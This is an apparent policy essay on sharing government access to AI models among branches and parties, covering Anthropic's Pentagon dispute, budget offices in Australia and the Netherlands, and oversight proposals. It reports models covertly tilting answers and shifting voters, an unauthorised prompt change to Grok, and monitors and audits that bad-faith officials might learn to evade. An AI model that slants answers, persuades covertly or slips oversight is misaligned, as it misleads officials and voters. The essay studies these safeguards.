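One argument for Anthropic's limits is that the law is hard to enforce in secret. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because in a classified programme the executive's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. People under secret surveillance seldom know enough to sue. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. A company that refuses to supply a tool for mass surveillance may therefore be one of the few outsiders able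 to obstruct such surveillance.

Anthropic's limits would have been a weak check. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Training the model to refuse would be a much stronger check, but the D.C. Circuit called that kind of restriction manipulation. Competition further weakens a company's limits. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. If only one company insists on a limit, the limit mostly affects which company gets the contract. Congress could impose the same limit on every supplier and on the Pentagon itself, which would also answer the objection that nobody elected Anthropic.

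### Shaping the answers

A company can change a model's answers without asking its customers. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Users noticed because the replies were bizarre, but a change that made every estimate of a carbon tax's effects slightly more pessimistic could go unnoticed for years.

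Models can also acquire a political tilt without anyone intending it. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. These judgments cannot show whether an answer is wrong, because an accurate answer can seem slanted if the evidence favours one party's policy.

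A model's tilt can affect what people decide. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three models. The models weren't told to persuade anyone, but the Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The effect might not have lasted until election day, since most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months.

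*Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, came closer to government work. About 300 Democrats and Republicans played a mayor dividing money among public services and could discuss their choices with a model, which in some cases the researchers had given a liberal or conservative bias. Participants who used a biased model moved their budgets towards its bias, even when it conflicted with their own party's views. The experiment suggests that party loyalty alone does not protect officials from a biased model, though real mayors also have advisers and opponents who would question such a change to the budget.

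President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tries to deal with tilt through government contracts. It tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can show that they comply by disclosing, for example, the model's instructions and test results. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

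The rule on hidden judgments is sensible, because officials can allow for a bias they know about. But the executive decides whether a supplier has complied, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. A president could therefore call an unwelcome answer biased and threaten to cancel the contract. The order does not bind Congress or the courts, but a company that adjusted its main model to satisfy the administration might sell the same model to Congress and the courts.

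### One model for every branch

Anthropic agreed in August 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government. A shared model would save money and give legislators analysis as good as the executive's. But if all three branches relied on the same model, they would find it harder to catch one another's mistakes.

Suppose an agency's plan contains an error, and the agency, a congressional committee and a court each have a probability p of missing it. Let s be the share of cases in which all three succeed or fail together because they rely on the same model. In the other cases their chances are independent. The probability that all three miss the error is

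s·p + (1 − s)·p³

If each of the three had a 20 percent chance of missing the error and they were fully independent, all three would miss it 0.8 percent of the time. Even if they shared the model's mistakes in half the cases, all three would miss it 10.4 percent of the time, or 13 times as often.

If agencies used the same model, its bias could also look like independent confirmation. The president's budget office and the Congressional Budget Office estimated different costs for the 2003 Medicare law, a sign that the cost was uncertain. If both had used the same model, they might have given the same figure, and nobody would have had reason to look further.

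Buying AI from several companies would help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even between models from different companies. Human analysts who work from different data would still be a useful check.

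### Can a government escape its supplier?

The events of 2026 suggest that a government can drop a supplier fairly quickly if it uses the model for ordinary office work. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself six months to do the same. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The NSA reportedly kept buying from Anthropic partly because rival models would not run on its older chips. Suppliers may therefore have the most leverage over security agencies, whose classified systems are the hardest to change.

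A government could also use an open-weight model, which its own engineers can retrain to stop refusing requests. The original developer's bias would still affect the answers unless someone found it. Chinese developers have trained models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings, so officials would also have reason to check for bias on less obvious subjects, such as trade.

The executive can also try to compel a company. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, and it is unclear whether that law could force a developer to drop its terms or retrain its model. The executive did carry out its threat to exclude Anthropic. The company could survive this, and the D.C. Circuit noted that its reported value had since passed $900 billion. A smaller company with one large government customer would find it much harder to refuse the government's demands.

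Congress as a whole could regulate suppliers, but a committee, a court or an opposition party in a dispute with its supplier can do little except switch to another. These bodies can also be harmed by the executive's disputes with suppliers. The agency that negotiated Anthropic's 2025 agreement for all three branches is part of the executive, and it suspended Claude on its own AI platform within hours of Trump's order. Congress could still buy Claude directly, but if fear of the president made the supplier reluctant to help, the company would be more an extension of the executive than a fourth branch of government.

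### Asking the AI who should have access

Cowen also wondered whether to ask the AI itself who should get access. The AI could help with part of the question, for example by estimating how much each additional user would raise the risk of a leak. But whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much secrecy people would give up for better oversight of the president, and a forecast cannot resolve their disagreement about that.

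If an AI were asked who should have access to it, the company that trained it would have an interest in the answer because it sells that access. Whoever asked could influence the answer by how they worded the question, or ask several models and publish the answer they preferred. If the AI recommended excluding the opposition, the opposition would have no reason to accept that and, once excluded, could not question the AI about its reasoning.

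## How could access be shared among branches and parties?

The best arrangement would probably give everyone an ordinary AI model and let an independent office use confidential government data on behalf of all parties. Australia and the Netherlands already have offices that do similar work with human analysts and keep parties' plans confidential while working on them. But the Australian office is short of money, the Dutch one cannot make parties take part, and neither shows how an office would handle military secrets.

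### Five arrangements

The five arrangements below could all use the same AI model, but they differ in who controls access to it. A country could combine several of them.

| Arrangement | Who decides who may ask | Who pays | Who can see the questions | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same service for everyone | A law or contract that guarantees access | Each user, or the state for all of them | The supplier, unless users run the model themselves | Secret data stay out, so the executive still knows more |
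| Guaranteed share for each branch | The leaders of each branch | The state, through each branch's budget | Each branch's own administrators | The majority in the legislature shuts out the minority |
| Independent office | The head of the office, under published rules | The legislature | The office's staff | Queues, budget cuts, or one bad assumption in everyone's figures |
| Tiers by security clearance | Mostly the executive, which grants clearances | Mostly the security agencies | Officials who watch for leaks | People who know the answer cannot use it in public |
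| Executive control | The president or prime minister | The executive | Executive officials | The executive hides unwelcome answers |

Suppose a government proposes a budget bill that cuts housing benefits and pays for a classified missile defence programme. It says the programme will cost $20 billion, but secret test reports suggest that $32 billion is more likely. The opposition wants to know the real cost and whether delaying the programme would save the benefits. (The case and its figures are fictional.)

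If everyone has the same service, limited to public data, the opposition gets a good analysis of the benefit cuts. For the missiles, the model can only use how far similar programmes went over budget, so its cost estimate might be anywhere between $18 billion and $45 billion. The minister correctly replies that the opposition hasn't seen the facts. Giving everyone the test reports would settle the argument, but it would also show foreign governments what is wrong with the missiles.

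A guaranteed share for each branch would help most under divided government. If the president's opponents control Congress, their budget committee can query the service freely and refuse to pass the bill until the defence department adds the test reports. In a parliament where the government has a majority, the same guarantee could leave the opposition without access, because the majority would control the legislature's account. The law could prevent this by reserving part of that account for each recognised opposition party. The courts' share would not affect the bill unless somebody sued.

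An analyst with a clearance at an independent office would give the AI service the test reports on a defence programme. The office could then tell the opposition, without showing it the reports, that the programme will probably cost much more than the government says and that a two-year delay would save only a third of the benefits. The answers could still reveal a secret. If the office refused to estimate the programme's cost, the opposition could ask for the total defence budget with and without the programme, then subtract. The office would therefore have to compare each answer with earlier ones and sometimes give only a range.

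Under tiers of clearance, opposition members of the defence committee see the $32 billion estimate but may not tell the colleague negotiating the budget. They can vote against the bill but can't explain why. The government can also claim that the opposition's experts have seen the evidence.

If the executive controls the service, the head of government can know that the likely cost is $32 billion and still tell the legislature it is $20 billion. Something similar happened in 2003, when Congress voted on Medicare without the actuary's estimates. Executive control is therefore the worst arrangement for deciding whether to buy the missiles, though it may be the right one for deciding whether to fire them, because it is fast and involves few outsiders.

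### Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office

Australia created its Parliamentary Budget Office in 2012, after independent members made it a condition of supporting a minority government. Any member of parliament can ask it what a policy would cost. *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office 2025-26* (Parkinson, 2026) describes the process. The member sends a detailed description of the policy. The office clarifies anything vague, asks government agencies for data it lacks, and builds or updates a model. It then sends back an estimate, along with the assumptions behind it and the main uncertainties. It does not advise members on how to improve a policy.

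Outside election campaigns, members can keep their requests and the office's answers secret. Agencies may not discuss the office's questions with ministers' staff, and nobody can obtain those questions through a freedom of information request. When the office has too much work, it puts non-government parties ahead of the governing party, whose members can ask the civil service. It also favours members who have rarely used it.

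Members use it heavily. In the parliament that ended in 2025, it received almost 3,000 requests and completed more than 2,600. Many requests contained several versions of a policy, so it produced 5,713 separate analyses. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 44 full-time staff.

Parties seem to value the secrecy. During a campaign, the office must publish any request for a costing along with its answer, and it received no such requests in the 2022 and 2025 campaigns. Secrecy may not be the only reason, since parties had usually obtained their costings by then. Even outside campaigns, members seldom release the results. They made only two public between April and June 2026, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's *Activity report* (2026).

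The office has become slower. In the year to June 2026, it received 326 requests, 20 percent more than in the equivalent year after the 2022 election. Its median response took 20 working days, against a benchmark of 15, and its backlog grew from 70 analyses to 118. Actual waits can be longer because the published times exclude days when a request is on hold. Parkinson found that including those days raised the median for 2024–25 from 15 to 22 days.

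More money would help, but the office has no minister to argue for it when the government prepares its budget, and a government that wanted less scrutiny could refuse to provide it. The parliamentary committee that oversees the office has backed an extra A$1.9 million a year, partly for ten more staff, according to Josh Burns MP's *Public Accounts and Audit Joint Committee* (2026).

A government could also make data harder to get. The Australian Treasury's *Australian Government Protocols Governing the Engagement between Commonwealth Bodies* says the rules on agencies' cooperation are government policy, so a government could probably tighten them without a vote in parliament. Agencies have cooperated well so far, answering 342 requests for information in the year to June 2026, almost all on time. The defence department answered two in the last quarter, but nothing suggests that its answers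 included secrets.

Some members told Parkinson that the office was a "black box", because they could not tell when an answer would arrive or how the office had reached it. Parties also dispute its assumptions. In 2025 the opposition Coalition proposed to save money by letting the civil service shrink as people left. The law requires the office to start from the government's budget forecasts, which did not include the future number of civil servants. The office inferred from other figures that the government already expected 22,500 fewer. This reduced the estimated savings from the Coalition's plan, and the Coalition called the starting point "fictitious", because ministers had denied planning such a cut.

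An AI service would also have had to choose which forecast to start from. Equal access therefore leaves some power with whoever writes the official forecast, which in Australia is the Treasury. Parkinson, who used to run the Treasury, opposes letting the Parliamentary Budget Office make its own economic forecasts. He argues that people trust the Treasury's forecasts and can compare them with the central bank's. His argument would be much weaker in a country where the executive had a record of slanting its forecasts.

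The office already uses AI to read request forms, summarise meetings and write code, but Parkinson calls its ability to produce a costing "unproven". Ordinary computer models have done more so far, cutting the work on some personal income tax proposals from two weeks to less than two hours. Parkinson also thinks AI would need all the office's data in one secure place, but some is now on staff laptops.

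### The Dutch planning bureau

The CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, analyses whole election programmes and publishes the results before people vote. It formally belongs to the economics ministry but does this work independently. It estimates how each programme would affect the public finances, household incomes and the economy, and presents the parties side by side. The Australian office publishes its report on the parties' promises only after the election. In 2025 that report ran to more than 2,500 pages and got little attention.

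Parties choose whether to take part, and one with expensive promises may do better by staying out. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) covered eight parties, and its *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025) covered ten, two of them for the first time. According to Lezerij, 27 parties stood in the 2025 election. Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which was leading the polls, was not among the ten covered.

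The CPB assesses a list of measures that each party submits, not the party's published programme, so voters may read promises that the CPB never examined. In its *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028*, the CPB promised to keep everything parties submitted strictly confidential and not to reveal who was taking part while the work was under way. It planned to give the parties all their results on 23 October 2023, about two weeks before publication. That gave them time to report factual mistakes and presumably to prepare explanations for poor results.

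The figures affect campaigns. In 2025 the CPB estimated that the plans of the VVD, a centre-right party, would raise the share of people in poverty from 2.8 to 3.5 percent by 2030. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that Eric van der Burg, a VVD member of parliament, admitted that poverty would increase and said his party was making "different choices". He could more easily have dismissed an estimate from a rival party.

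Critics think politicians trust the figures too much. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, calls the 300-page report a maze and complains that Frans Timmermans, then leader of the main left-wing party, used its poverty figures to attack the VVD on television. Wynia's Week's *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21* objects that the CPB assumes the same underlying growth trend for every party, which would give too little credit to a party whose policies raise long-run growth.

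Both of these are opinion articles, but the point about growth is serious, because a mistake in a shared assumption affects every comparison. The CPB itself warned in 2023 that the direction and relative size of the differences between parties were more informative than the exact results. It also left out measures worth less than €200 million that year, double the 2021 limit (CPB, 2023). AI might make it practical to include smaller measures and to test each programme under several assumptions about growth.

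Parties have also used the CPB after an election. In 2026 the three parties forming a coalition asked it and PBL, the environmental planning bureau, to analyse their agreement (CPB and PBL, *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*, 2026). A shared analysis like this could reduce one of the problems Cowen raised about coalitions, because a small party would not need its partners' permission to get an estimate it could trust.

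### Reports to committees, logs and whistleblowers

An independent office would help legislators analyse a bill but would not show them how the executive was using its own AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could build government AI to send committees updates in real time, report suspected abuses to Congress, or comply with subpoenas automatically. In the missile case, such a system could show the defence committee that the executive had an estimate $12 billion higher than the published one.

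The main practical objection is the number of false alarms. Suppose agencies use AI a million times a year, ten of those uses are abuses, and a monitor catches nine of them but also flags one in a thousand harmless uses. The committee would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real ones. Another AI could sort the alerts, but people would still have to check the ones it dismissed. A president would also argue that some of the reports breached his right to confidential advice.

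O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the other branches, especially the courts, may need to adopt AI faster than they otherwise would. Congress has already done some of this by approving chatbots for its staff under internal rules, without a new law. But faster adoption would not give Congress or the courts records that the executive withholds. Automatic reporting was still a research question in May 2026.

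Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, so that officials could not legally delete them at will. Software would flag suspicious entries for oversight bodies, and GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than people are, because it writes out its reasoning and leaves records that other AI systems can search.

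Caputo's proposal would give agencies a reason to keep such records. Each AI system would have a dossier describing its purpose, tests and every version change. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI to a set standard, rather than because of its expertise alone. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applied, and the agency would have to consult the public again.

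The best argument against relying on logs and audits comes from Peterson's formal model. Audits help at first because they deter blatant abuses. After that, making reviews more standardised and easier to audit can increase the danger, because a later government acting in bad faith can see clearly what it can get away with. Peterson still thinks audits are often necessary. Limiting how many times an official may revise and resubmit the same request, or changing some of the tests without warning, would make it harder to learn how to pass the review.

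The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, including some that public authorities use, to log events automatically. But this requirement had not taken effect by December 2026, and the act exempts military and national security uses, where secrecy is greatest.

Forethought also wants people in national security agencies to be able to report abuses to Congress more freely. Such reporting matters more if AI takes over the work of officials who might have spoken up. A 1998 American law lets intelligence employees report to the congressional intelligence committees, but only after going through an inspector general. A more direct route could expose secret operations, and an employee who sees only part of an operation may misjudge it. Allowing direct reports only to cleared committee staff would reduce the risk of exposure.

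Congress could add any of these measures to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Forethought considers the easiest route because Congress has to pass them. It is unclear whether Congress had added any by December 2026.

### AI that follows the law, not just orders

Law-following AI would refuse an illegal order even if the president gave it. Developers would train government systems to check whether an action is legal before taking it. If an official asked such a system to search tax returns for damaging facts about an opposition candidate, it would refuse, as a civil servant should.

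The hardest problem is whose reading of the law the AI should follow. The Justice Department considered the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional for weeks before any judge ruled on it. During that time, an AI that followed the department's lawyers would have let the White House delete its records, while one that followed the act would have refused. If the AI follows the president's lawyers, the president can change its behaviour by getting a new opinion from them. But an AI that relies on its own reading could misread a statute and stop officials from carrying out a lawful policy.

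O'Keefe (2026) concedes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that law-following AI cannot close loopholes, because using one is legal. Even an AI with a perfect understanding of the law could therefore help an official exploit them. Forethought lists other open questions, such as which laws a law-following requirement should cover and how sure the AI must be before it refuses. Its more modest alternative would only forbid AI to help undermine the constitutional order. President Trump's 2025 order on neutral AI sets some rules for how government models answer, and Forethought would like Congress to improve these rules and make them law. It is not clear that any legislature had required law-following AI by December 2026.

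### Approval by the legislature

O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous government AI systems one by one. Congress would first ban certain uses of advanced AI that it had not specifically permitted. He suggests covering criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the domestic use of troops. To get permission, the president would describe the system to Congress, including its test results, its safeguards, and who could use it and for what. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to allow the system. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face penalties.

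Agencies could still build and test prototypes, and simple AI tools would not need approval. Congress could make an approval expire after a few years, or end automatically if the executive ignored the conditions attached to it. O'Keefe compares the process to Senate confirmation of senior officials. If one AI did the work of a whole department, choosing it would matter at least as much as choosing the department's head.

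O'Keefe acknowledges the most compelling objection, that Congress is polarised and slow. If Congress could not agree, prosecutors would go without a useful tool even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. He replies that automating the executive without stronger oversight would be worse. A president could also veto the scheme's original ban. The scheme was still only a proposal in May 2026, and it is unclear whether Congress had taken it up by December.

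Most analysis of budgets and policies would fall outside the ban, so O'Keefe's suggestion for a new congressional AI office is more relevant to that work. The office would have separate majority and minority staff, a shared neutral staff, and experts with security clearances and secure computers. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Partisan staff would probably ask harder questions than the neutral analysts at Australia's budget office, though fewer people would trust their answers. The shared staff could produce estimates for the party staffs to challenge.

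### What each arrangement gives up

A party will not test an unpopular idea if its rivals can read the question, but secret questions make abuse harder to find. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office deals with this by publishing how many requests it gets and how long they take, but not their content. An AI service could go further and keep the opposition's questions in a sealed log. Without reading the questions, an auditor could check whether every party got answers equally fast. A judge could open the log if there was evidence that a member was selling answers.

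The executive's log should be easier to inspect, because the executive can act on the answers it gets. Cleared committee members from both parties could inspect it after a delay. But a president could avoid this rule by using a commercial chatbot (Trump has reportedly used Grok), so the rule would have to cover official business on any system.

Wider access also increases the risk of leaks. If each user has a one in a thousand chance of causing a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 4.3 percent for an office of 44 people and 41 percent for all 535 members of Congress. But a spy who broke into the office could read every party's questions, including those that revealed plans the parties were hiding from each other. Keeping each party's log of questions on a separate system would limit the damage.

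Equal access can also be slow. An estimate that takes 20 working days arrives too late for an amendment being voted on that week. AI could shorten the wait, but members would probably ask many more questions if answers were quick. Giving every party a fixed number of urgent questions would stop the largest party from filling the queue.

The executive sometimes cannot wait. Forethought accepts that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and that this delay could harm a democracy that has foreign rivals. In an emergency, the president should be able to use the service immediately and account for that use later. But a budget bill takes months, so there is time to give everyone who must vote on it the same analysis.

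| Arrangement | Political advantage | Security risk | Strength of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same service for everyone | Small, but favours people with private data, money or skilled staff | Low if the service uses only public data | Good on public matters, weak on secret ones |
| Guaranteed share for each branch | Favours the majority party in the legislature | Moderate, and higher if many legislators can use secret data | Strong under divided government, weak when one party controls both branches |
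| Independent office | Small if the opposition gets fair priority | Moderate, because few people have access but one breach could expose every party | Strong on costs and forecasts if the office has enough money and data |
| Tiers by security clearance | Favours the executive and a few senior legislators | Low to moderate, depending on the number of cleared users | Moderate, because those who know the most can say the least |
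| Executive control | Large for the president or governing party | Low from outsiders, but thousands of officials may still have access | Weak |
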